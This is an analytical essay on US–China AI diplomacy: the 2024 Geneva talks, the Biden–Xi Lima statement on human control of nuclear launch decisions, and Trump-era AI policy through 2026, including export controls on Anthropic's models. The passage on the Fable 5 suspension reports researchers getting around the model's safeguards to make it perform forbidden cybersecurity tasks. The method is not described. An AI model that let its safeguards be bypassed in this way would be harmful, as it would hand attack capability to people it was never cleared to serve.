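| Subject | American summary | Chinese summary |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of the meeting | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
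| Main message | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy for the world to benefit from it | AI should serve people, and the UN should be the main channel for governing it |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American restrictions on China in AI |
| Export controls | Not mentioned | Covered by the complaint, though not named |
| Nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Next steps | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the two presidents agreed in San Francisco |

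English translations of the Chinese complaint differ in strength. Geopolitechs translated it as "restrictions and pressure". CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government republished on its website, uses "restrictions and repression". The word translated as "pressure" or "repression", *daya*, means holding a rival down, so "pressure" is too mild.

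Watson did not say what misuse of AI by China the United States was complaining about (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). Geopolitechs guessed that the complaint concerned surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and thought the administration had to be seen raising these issues because it faced an election.

Two years later, four unnamed participants gave a blunter account in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They recalled that the American delegation arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese dismissed its worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. The article does not give the participants' nationalities, but it is written from the American delegation's perspective.

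Their recollections don't fully match reports from the time. Officials said in briefings before the meeting that they expected no concrete result, which is hard to reconcile with "high hopes". In the Bloomberg report, published the same month, officials on both sides also stressed a shared wish to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer. The Chinese delegation may have taken that danger seriously while still having little patience for the idea of AI escaping human control. Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed on a statement about AI and nuclear weapons.

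### The Chinese objection

Chinese officials and scholars based their arguments on what the United States was doing at the time. In *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, Li Haidong of the China Foreign Affairs University said that Washington tended to weaponize AI to keep its own advantage and suppress China's development. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, saw no sign that American hardliners would change their attitude, but said that China still hoped to cooperate. The newspaper also cited a Reuters report from earlier that month that the Biden administration was considering new limits on Chinese access to the most advanced American AI models, in addition to the limits on chips.

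Privately, Chinese experts seem to have made much the same argument. Geopolitechs, whose writer had attended several meetings between Chinese and foreign specialists in the months before Geneva, reported that most of the Chinese participants cared chiefly about China's "right to development" and how far American controls would go. Some also thought China was already ahead in regulating AI, and did not see why Washington should be the one teaching safety. Chinese companies had to watermark AI output, show that their training data was legal and submit to safety evaluations, while the United States relied mostly on voluntary promises from its companies.

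Not all state media coverage was hostile. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), a China Daily article, quoted experts who called the meeting a positive sign.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, went further, telling the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". This is an American account of Chinese thinking, and Sullivan has a stake in it. Chhabra, who co-led the delegation, was on his staff, and the American approach to the talks looks better if Chinese suspicion doomed them.

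The Chinese statements from 2024 accuse the United States of using restrictions to contain China, but they do not call the safety talks themselves part of that containment. That idea appears in a Chinese source only in 2026, when Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). The warning makes Sullivan's account more believable, although it concerned talks with a different administration.

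Beijing might worry about the talks even if Washington offered them in good faith. A limit on model capabilities, even one applied equally to both countries, would favour whichever country was ahead when it took effect, and in 2024 that was the United States. Washington could also cite failure to meet a shared safety standard as a new reason to refuse exports. The Korea Times column argues that Chinese officials fear this, having watched the United States use "national security" to justify blacklists.

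Sullivan's defence of the chip controls gives the Chinese reading some support. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said the controls were meant to give the United States a national security advantage, and that denying China high-end computing power would help America win the race to very powerful AI. The host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether Beijing might be right to conclude that the United States was trying to hold it down. Sullivan replied that the aim was to withhold an input to military and intelligence power, not to deny Chinese patients an AI doctor, but he conceded that the same chips serve both purposes and that nobody could reliably separate the two.

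Sullivan saw no contradiction between the export controls and the talks. His model was arms control with the Soviet Union, in which each side built up its own capabilities and still discussed shared dangers. The comparison is reasonable, but both superpowers already had large nuclear arsenals when they negotiated their main limits. A government that expects to be behind for years has more reason to ask whether the talks are meant to manage a shared risk or to get it to accept being behind.

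### Why did the talks achieve so little?

Geopolitechs called the Geneva talks a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" and considered it a success that the two sides could sit down calmly at all. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, counts the talks as a failure. They met the goal American officials had set beforehand, which was to exchange views. But the delegations talked past each other, and the two governments never held a second round under Biden.

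**Distrust of American aims** is the explanation with the most support in China's own words. Xi raised export controls at Woodside, the delegation raised them in Geneva, and the ministry publicized the protest. Even so, Xi accepted the talks when controls were already in force, and China co-sponsored a UN resolution on AI with the United States in March 2024 and agreed to the Lima statement that November. Distrust probably made Beijing unwilling to discuss limits on its own frontier systems without getting something in return. Singer writes that "chips for safety", a trade of looser export controls for Chinese safety commitments, was rejected in 2024, so no such trade was available.

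Distrust also explains some of the evidence poorly. Officials who feared a trap would probably argue about terms, but the Americans in Geneva had not proposed any. The participants instead remembered being told that their concerns were theoretical.

Many American analysts now attribute the stall in the talks to **the Foreign Ministry's leading role**. Singer writes that the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that sending diplomats instead of engineers greatly limited the substance of the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also connect the stall to the make-up of the delegations and want both countries to pair senior officials with technical experts.

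Geopolitechs pointed out that although the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department normally handles negotiations on global AI governance, its department for North America and Oceania led the delegation in Geneva. That suggests Beijing put managing its relationship with Washington ahead of discussing AI. But the delegation also included the agencies that regulate AI in China, which the R Street account leaves out. The public record doesn't show how much officials from those agencies knew about frontier models or how much they spoke.

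Beijing may also have seen the meeting as a dispute over trade restrictions and sent people who knew about them. Putting diplomats in charge could also have spared it from choosing between the rival agencies that Sheehan had described. More engineers would have improved the discussion of testing, but they would have had the same instructions on export controls.

The best explanation for how the day went is that the two sides really did disagree about which risks mattered. Sullivan thought Chinese officials found talk of misaligned or uncontrollable AI "a bit abstract" because China was focused on using AI across its economy. The newsletter Geopolitechs independently described the same divide in May 2024. American experts kept asking whether China took existential risks seriously, and they counted AI that helps people make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons among those risks. The newsletter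 replied that such risks might still need concrete research to prove they existed.

The two governments also had different powers at home. Karman Lucero wrote in Project Syndicate in August 2024 that the US government has broad authority over AI in national security but leaves most other AI governance to sector-specific regulators. In the dialogue, Washington likewise concentrated on concrete risks that it could manage directly. Chinese agencies had spent years regulating what AI systems produce, and had less reason to start with the most extreme cases.

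Later changes in Chinese opinion fit this explanation. By 2026, according to Singer, a Shanghai laboratory had built its own tests for extreme risks. In September 2026 Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, wrote that China and the United States were beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety, which implies that they had agreed less before.

Some Americans doubt that the difference was ever as large as Chinese officials made it seem. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, questions Chinese claims to be uninterested in very powerful AI and unaware of its risks. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety without heavy pressure. Playing down a danger that the other side fears is a sensible tactic for a government that wants concessions in return for addressing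 it. China had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, which warned of potentially catastrophic harm from frontier models, so its officials knew the argument. Sullivan had every reason to suspect a tactic, but he believed that Xi and Wang sincerely wanted some form of cooperation and felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

The approaching election explains the lack of a second round of talks better than it explains the first round. When the delegations met in Geneva, the vote was less than six months away and Biden had eight months left in his term. Geopolitechs reported that Chinese officials and companies had little confidence in American regulation, partly because Biden's executive order on AI might not survive the election. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned a week after the meeting that a Trump administration might suspend the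 talks.

No Chinese official publicly gave the election as a reason for holding back, and an exchange of views requires so little commitment that even a government certain of a change in Washington could take part. Sullivan thought that Beijing saw the dialogue as "a longer-term process", but delay mattered because Biden had only 14 months left in office at the time of the Woodside summit. The two governments took six of those months to hold their first meeting, in Geneva. Sullivan later urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue and found little interest. Xiao notes that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026, two years after the Geneva meeting, to start an official dialogue.

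## Was the 2024 Biden–Xi statement on AI and nuclear weapons settled in advance?

In Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the US election, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials almost certainly agreed on the wording before the two presidents met, but no public source shows when. The date would help explain why Beijing made this promise to a president with 65 days left in office.

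### How officials prepare a summit result

Presidents rarely draft anything at a summit. Envoys choose a few subjects where a result looks possible, and their staffs exchange wording and clear it with the ministries concerned. The leaders receive notes that include the agreed points and confirm those points in the meeting. Each government then publishes its own readout.

In diplomacy, a deliverable is a result that officials prepare for leaders to announce. It is a pre-negotiated outcome if officials settled its substance before the leaders met. The two sides must agree on every word of a joint statement, but each can leave what it dislikes out of its own readout.

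Three days before the Lima meeting, an official described the preparations for Woodside in the White House's *Background Press Call on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The official said the administration had concentrated on military communication, counternarcotics and AI, and had looked for "small steps forward" in each so that it could deliver results.

Officials were less open before Woodside itself. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023), six days before the summit, a reporter asked whether AI would come up, and an official said only that it was possible. Another reporter asked whether to expect a joint statement and got no answer. Officials have good reason to keep quiet about a planned announcement, since the leaders will want to make it themselves and it may still fall through. Their silence before a summit is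 therefore weak evidence that they have nothing ready.

Leaders sometimes settle a point that their staffs could not. In the same call, officials said that China had been reluctant to restore military communications and that Biden would "press assertively" for them. At Woodside, Xi agreed to restore them. The officials may have overstated the difficulty to make the result look bigger, but preparation doesn't guarantee agreement on everything.

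### Seventeen months of American requests

In a June 2023 speech covered by the Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*, Sullivan said that the administration would seek a global accord barring AI from authorizing the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision. The United States had already made this commitment for its own arsenal in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, so it was asking China to match its own policy.

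A few days before the Woodside summit, the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi were "poised to pledge" a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. The story, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, cited two unnamed sources.

Bishop (2023), in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, a newsletter on Chinese politics, wrote that he "would be shocked" if Biden and Xi made a pledge about AI in weapons at their 2023 meeting, and that he had heard a working group was more likely. As he expected, the presidents agreed to talks on AI and made no pledge about weapons.

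The sources may have seen a draft that Beijing then rejected, or they may have mistaken an American hope for an agreement. Someone may also have leaked the idea to pressure the other side. Nothing published shows that a draft existed in 2023.

After the Lima statement, the two governments set up no formal talks on AI in nuclear command. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, Biden's aides told the New York Times that Sullivan would keep discussing the subject with Wang Yi. This suggests the two men had already been discussing it, and it is the best clue to where the Lima sentence came from, because the Geneva talks in May 2024 apparently did not cover nuclear decisions. Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported this about Geneva in a Reuters article from Lima, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, and added that Washington had spent months trying to overcome China's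 resistance to any nuclear arms talks.

American officials also publicly asked China and Russia to commit to human control of nuclear weapons. In May 2024, Paul Dean of the State Department told reporters that the United States, Britain and France had all promised to leave nuclear decisions to humans. He said Washington "would welcome a similar statement" from China and Russia, according to Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won’t control nuclear weapons*.

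Sullivan spent 14 hours in meetings in Beijing that August, including some with Xi, Wang and Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs China's armed forces. In the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), he mentioned work towards a second round of talks on AI safety and risk but did not mention a statement on nuclear weapons.

In September China passed up another chance to make the promise. At a summit on military AI in Seoul, 60 of about 100 governments adopted a non-binding document calling for human control over nuclear weapons. China was not among them, GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reported that day.

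On a White House call on 13 November, a reporter asked which one or two agreements Biden most wanted from his last meeting with Xi. The official who answered said there was no long list of deliverables and did not mention nuclear weapons. Three days later, the two governments had an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons.

### What Sullivan said about it

In Lima, one reporter pointed out to Sullivan that China had refused the Seoul document and asked how its position had changed. Another began a question with "you obviously negotiated this ahead of time". According to the White House transcript, Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." His reply did not say whether the two sides had negotiated the agreement before the meeting.

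That answer leaves open whether officials had settled the text, but other details of the day suggest that they had. The meeting lasted 90 minutes, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). In that time the presidents discussed the war in Ukraine, North Korean troops, Taiwan, the South China Sea, Haiti, chip controls and detained Americans, among other things, which seems to leave little time to compose a sentence on nuclear weapons. Sullivan also mentioned that they had set their notes aside towards the end, which implies that they had been using them until then.

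Sullivan was more forthcoming after leaving office. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), an essay first published in 2025, he wrote that the statement took "more than a year of negotiation". If that timing is exact, the negotiation began before the Woodside summit.

The dates in the former official's account fit what others reported at the time, from Sullivan's speech in June 2023 to the plan for further talks with Wang, although a former official has an interest in making a short sentence sound difficult to negotiate. CEPA, a Washington think tank, inferred from the Lima briefing that the two governments had discussed the subject in much more depth than outsiders had guessed.

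"Negotiation" could still mean either that the two sides exchanged drafts for a year or that Sullivan kept raising the idea and Wang kept declining until shortly before Lima.

### Comparing the two readouts

The two governments issued no joint statement. The American text is in the White House readout of the meeting. China's Foreign Ministry published an English version, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). The Chinese-language text is in a Xinhua report by Han and Yang.

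| Point | White House | Chinese ministry, in English | Xinhua, in Chinese (translated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier talks | "Candid and constructive dialogue on AI" | The same words | Candid and constructive dialogue on AI governance |
| UN resolutions | Each country co-sponsored the other's | The same | The same |
| Risk and safety | Need to address AI risks and improve AI safety | Absent | Absent |
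| Cooperation | Need to improve it | Need to enhance it | Need to strengthen it |
| Benefits | "Promote AI for good for all" | The same words | Promote AI that does good and benefits everyone |
| Nuclear weapons | Leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use them | Leaders "stressed the need to maintain human control" over that decision | Human control of the decision to use them should be maintained |
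| Military AI | Leaders stressed careful thought about risks and "prudent and responsible" development | Absent | Absent |

The two governments' English wording on nuclear weapons is identical except for the opening verb. If each had summarized the conversation separately, the wording would probably have differed more.

The Chinese-language report makes the shared points in the same order as the American readout. Chinese translators could have copied the English, but that would not explain the shared order. The American readout did come out first, and Renshaw and Hunnicutt had it while they were still waiting for a response from the Foreign Ministry.

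The White House also seems to have adopted some Chinese wording. "AI for good for all" is awkward in English and closely resembles the name of a plan China had launched at the United Nations that September, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. American officials are unlikely to have come up with the phrase on their own, so it looks like part of a passage the two sides wrote together.

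The differences show what Beijing was unwilling to endorse publicly. It left out the words about AI risk and safety, as it had in its account of Woodside, and the whole sentence on military AI. A possible reason for the second omission comes from Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) that China often resists promises of "responsible" military conduct because it considers the word politically charged. But China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had called for a prudent and responsible attitude to military AI, so the word alone is unlikely to explain the omission.

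Chinese readers also got a less emphatic version. The Xinhua report makes the point about nuclear weapons at the end of a long sentence about AI governance, after the UN resolutions and international cooperation. Only the ministry's English version puts the point in a separate sentence and uses the verb "stressed".

In the Chinese readout, Xi says the two teams worked out seven guiding principles "through consultations". These are general principles for the whole relationship, such as mutual respect and open communication, and none is about nuclear weapons or AI, so his remark does not show that the statement on AI and nuclear weapons was settled in advance.

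Documents show that Washington asked for the promise from June 2023, that China declined a version of it in September 2024, and that both governments published nearly the same English words in November. The only evidence for a year of negotiation is Sullivan's account. The matching language and the short meeting strongly suggest that officials agreed on the text before the presidents met. Nobody has said publicly who drafted the sentence or when Beijing accepted it.

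### What the sentence covers

The Lima promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which makes it narrower than many descriptions of it. The Los Angeles Times, for example, wrote that both sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Command and control also includes the satellites and radars that detect an attack, the analysis given to leaders, and the links that carry an order to the missiles. A government could let AI identify an incoming attack and recommend a response, and still keep the promise as long as a person gave the order.

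American policy goes further. In a declaration with Britain and France, which a State Department official quoted to Breaking Defense, the United States promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. "Informing" covers the warning and analysis that come before an order. The Seoul document used similarly broad language about "all actions".

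A reporter asked Sullivan how China's position had changed, but perhaps the United States had changed its own position by asking for less. China refused a broad promise in Seoul in September and accepted a narrow one in November. It may also have had other reasons to refuse in Seoul, since that document covered much more than nuclear weapons and came out of a conference that an American ally was hosting.

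Neither readout defines "human control". The term could describe a leader who has an hour to question a recommendation and, arguably, one who has two minutes to approve it. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear* pointed out that the two countries would still have to settle details such as what counts as autonomy if they pursued a formal agreement.

### Does preparation make a promise less sincere?

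Some of the record of the Lima summit suggests that officials finished the statement beforehand. If so, the presidents were reciting from their notes, and the public learned little about what either of them believed. Biden wanted his last meeting with Xi to cement what he had achieved, and a statement on nuclear weapons made a good final headline. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) called it "a big victory" for Biden.

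But Beijing refused to agree to the sentence for a year, which suggests that Chinese officials thought it would commit them to something, or at least that it was worth withholding. If it had been only for show, they could have agreed to it much sooner, at Woodside, after Dean's appeal in May, or in Seoul.

Preparation can also be a reason to take a promise more seriously. A leader's unplanned remark may surprise the officials who would have to carry it out, and they can quietly drop it later. The relevant agencies have normally had a chance to object to a prepared text before it is published. Agreed wording also leaves less room for argument afterwards. The two official English versions of the Lima sentence differ by one verb, whereas Bessent alone gave several versions of what Trump and Xi agreed about military AI in 2026.

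For China, this argument depends on a step that outsiders cannot check. The armed forces would presumably have to consent to a sentence on nuclear weapons in Xi's name, but no source describes their part in it. Sullivan met Zhang in August, so he had access to the military leadership. In public, he linked that meeting to Taiwan, the South China Sea, cyber issues and contacts between the two militaries, but not to human control of nuclear weapons.

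Prior negotiation is also better evidence of China's future conduct than of America's. Xi and Wang were still in office after January 2025, along with most of the officials who would have approved the text, but the American negotiators left with Biden. The Pentagon's rule on human control predated the Lima statement and did not depend on it, but a new president could drop the statement without consulting anyone who had worked on it. Sullivan replied "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether Trump's team had given any assurance that it would carry out the agreement.

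### Why agree with a president who was leaving?

The simplest explanation is that the promise required China to give up almost nothing. No Chinese leader is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war, and Xi has spent years tightening his personal control of the armed forces. China also says it would never use nuclear weapons first. The narrow wording left it free to use AI in early warning, where speed matters most. China did not need much trust in the next president, because it would lose very little if Trump ignored the promise.

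But the promise would have been about as easy to make in 2023, so its ease cannot explain the timing. China also had little to gain. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use* (2024), published that July, argued that keeping AI out of nuclear command was "never an enticing option" for China as a negotiating point, and cited the US policy of 2022. Because the United States already followed that rule, it had nothing new to offer in return for the same promise from China.

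By November, Trump's election had changed the political situation. Xi used the Lima meeting to address the next administration as well as Biden. He said that China was ready to work with Trump's team, and the Chinese readout refers to ensuring "a smooth transition of the relationship". By agreeing to the sentence, China put an example of successful cooperation on the record just before Trump took office and gave its diplomats a text they could later quote to his officials.

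But a government that valued the promise as a bargaining chip would have saved it for Trump, who could still offer something in return. Making it to Biden showed that Beijing either thought the promise had little bargaining value or doubted Trump would offer anything for it.

This reasoning assumes that China agreed after the election on 5 November. If Wang accepted the wording in September or October, Beijing did not yet know whether Trump or Kamala Harris would be the next president. It knew only that Biden was leaving, because he had withdrawn from the race in July. In that case the statement was a general precaution for a change of president, not for Trump in particular. Sullivan told reporters in August that his Chinese hosts recognized elections and transitions as "sensitive periods".

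Xi may also have meant it. Sullivan thought Xi's interest in cooperating on AI was sincere. The year of resistance counts against this explanation, as does the removal of every reference to risk and safety from the Chinese readout. Someone sincerely worried about AI in general would have had no reason to cut those words. Xi could still have been sincere about nuclear weapons alone.

Beijing had most likely never objected to the principle and had been waiting to agree until doing so would benefit it. The last meeting with Biden provided that opportunity, and the modest wording made agreeing easy.

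### Was the promise too easy?

Critics had called such a pledge easy before Biden and Xi made it. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" not to let AI control nuclear weapons. *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024) quotes Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, calling strict human control "a low bar to clear."

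Sullivan replies that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". He writes that Chinese officials distrust American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Agreeing with Washington would therefore set China somewhat apart from Moscow. The risk of friction with Russia would make China's promise slightly more credible, although Sullivan does not say whether Russia objected.

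The record supports his view that such language is hard to get, and not only from China. In 2023 the State Department removed a promise of human control over nuclear weapons from its own declaration on military AI. Bonnie Jenkins, the official in charge, said other governments had wanted much more discussion of the subject, and she did not want the passage to become "a stumbling block" for them. Getting Beijing to accept the promise was therefore an achievement, since Washington had been unable to keep it even in a text it wrote itself.

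Sullivan's reply does not address the complaint that nobody can check whether China keeps its word. No foreign inspector will see how a Chinese launch order is produced. He accepts that verification is harder for AI than for nuclear arms, because algorithms cannot be counted the way missiles can.

Verification may matter less than usual here, because a leader who gave up control over his own nuclear weapons would mostly endanger himself. But for the same reason, the promise probably did not change what either country would have done. Sullivan conceded as much in Lima, where he said there was no "imminent risk" of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI.

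Its main value would then lie in what it made possible. Sullivan later called it "a breaking of the seal", and Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) judged the reassurance itself perhaps less important than the demonstration that major powers could agree on the subject.

McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, does not share that hope, although he thinks the promise was sensible. He expects nuclear weapons to be "a class of one", the only military capability for which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. An agreement on AI safety would probably also limit what China could develop, which the Lima sentence does not do. China's agreement in Lima is therefore poor evidence that it would accept such limits, whichever president proposed them.

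## What did the second Trump administration change in US AI policy, and what did it keep?

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and any later president can revoke it by signing another. Biden had also used the order to set out what the United States wanted from other governments, so foreign officials had to work out how much of American policy had ended with it.

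### What changed at the handover

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), placed two main duties on companies. Developers of the largest models had to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests, and cloud providers were to report foreign customers who trained large models on their computers. Biden also told American officials to lead work on an international framework for managing AI's risks. Trump signed a replacement three days after revoking the order. The replacement's stated aim was "global AI dominance" (U.S. Code, text accompanying *15 U.S.C. § 9401*).

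On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up to test frontier models, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government technology news site MeriTalk quotes Lutnick as saying that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute's tests were voluntary, and it had no power to limit companies.

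Lutnick wanted the new centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and to look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* also assigned it to guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. European testers who had dealt with the old institute as colleagues now faced an office instructed to resist some of their own governments' rules.

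American observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), at Harvard, saw "a deeper change in national priorities", away from managing long-term risk and towards speed and competition. Carvao was right about the priorities, but the center's testing continued, much as MacKenzie expected.

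The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. In *Executive Order Seeks to Challenge Restrictive State AI Laws*, Edwards (2026) counts more than 90 federal actions in the plan, under the headings of innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan's opening page, as transcribed online by Chiang, describes "unquestioned and unchallenged" American leadership as a national security imperative.

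The most important part of Trump's AI policy for other governments was a programme to sell them American AI. Trump ordered officials to promote "full-stack" exports, which VOA, the US government's broadcaster, described as packages of hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care and farming. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, presented the offer at a summit in India in February 2026. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes his speech there as a rejection of global governance "for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". The Biden administration had invited other governments to help write rules, whereas the Trump administration invited them to buy American systems and called the purchase a form of independence.

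### What survived it

Both administrations wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI, especially of China. Biden's order presented responsible innovation as the way to lead, and Sullivan later defended the chip controls as a way to win the race to very powerful AI. A Chinese official who had concluded in 2024 that Washington wanted to keep China behind had no reason to change that view in 2025, although the chip rules changed several times.

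The government also kept testing frontier models. CAISI stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact for testing. Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving the government early access to their models since 2024, when Biden was president, and other leading laboratories agreed to do the same in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. However, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes CAISI as underfunded, without a confirmed director, and with no authority to restrict a model.

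In June 2026, the Trump administration introduced export controls on AI models that were harsher than Biden's. Biden's Commerce Department had put export controls on models as well as chips, but Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration was not enforcing the model controls when it introduced the new ones.

### June 2026: a voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

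In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The White House prepared an executive order in response, but Trump pulled it at the last moment. Technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the signing (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the decision to concern that the order could make American companies less competitive.

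On 2 June, Trump signed a new version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under it, the National Security Agency runs classified tests of cyber ability and decides which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order specifies that this section does not authorize a mandatory licence for releasing a model. The law firm Lewis Brisbois still called the order a "notable departure" for an administration that had resisted measures likely to slow AI companies.

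Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to take two models off the market. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. McGuire recalled that Biden's officials had generally exempted foreigners inside the United States from such controls because of the harm to American business. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

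Officials had heard that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in saying this, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. An unnamed White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to Politico, as quoted by the Atlantic Council.

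Commerce relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June it let a list of American organizations use Mythos 5 (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). On the day Commerce lifted them, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons.

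The government treated OpenAI similarly but less harshly. At the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, calls these events "a stark contradiction" of the 2 June order. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion about licensing.

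Commerce did not technically break the order, because the disclaimer covers only the section that creates the voluntary framework, and the department acted under a separate export law. Whether that law authorized the directive is unsettled, since export controls usually target a particular use of a technology, such as building a weapon, and this directive covered every use by every foreigner. But a foreign official who read the whole order on 2 June would have had no warning of what happened on 12 June.

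The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. On 9 September, advocacy groups asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was unknown whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could directly affect Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

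### A new name and a promise of self-policing

Trump promoted the name "super intelligence" to other governments before he ordered American agencies to adopt it on 29 September 2026. In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, he argued that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", and Kratsios repeated the new term at the Security Council the next day, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Three days after the speech, the White House announced that China had agreed to the term, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

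Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* contains the full text of that order. Federal officials must write "super intelligence" or "SI" wherever the law allows, but the legal meaning is unchanged. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. That would include a spam filter. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so a foreign reader could easily think an American statement on SI is about much rarer and more dangerous systems than the ones it actually covers.

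The definition may also change. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new one to put before Congress. The existing definition applies only until a later presidential action or an act of Congress replaces it. A government that agrees to a text about SI would be wise to include its own definition in that text.

On the same day, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control:

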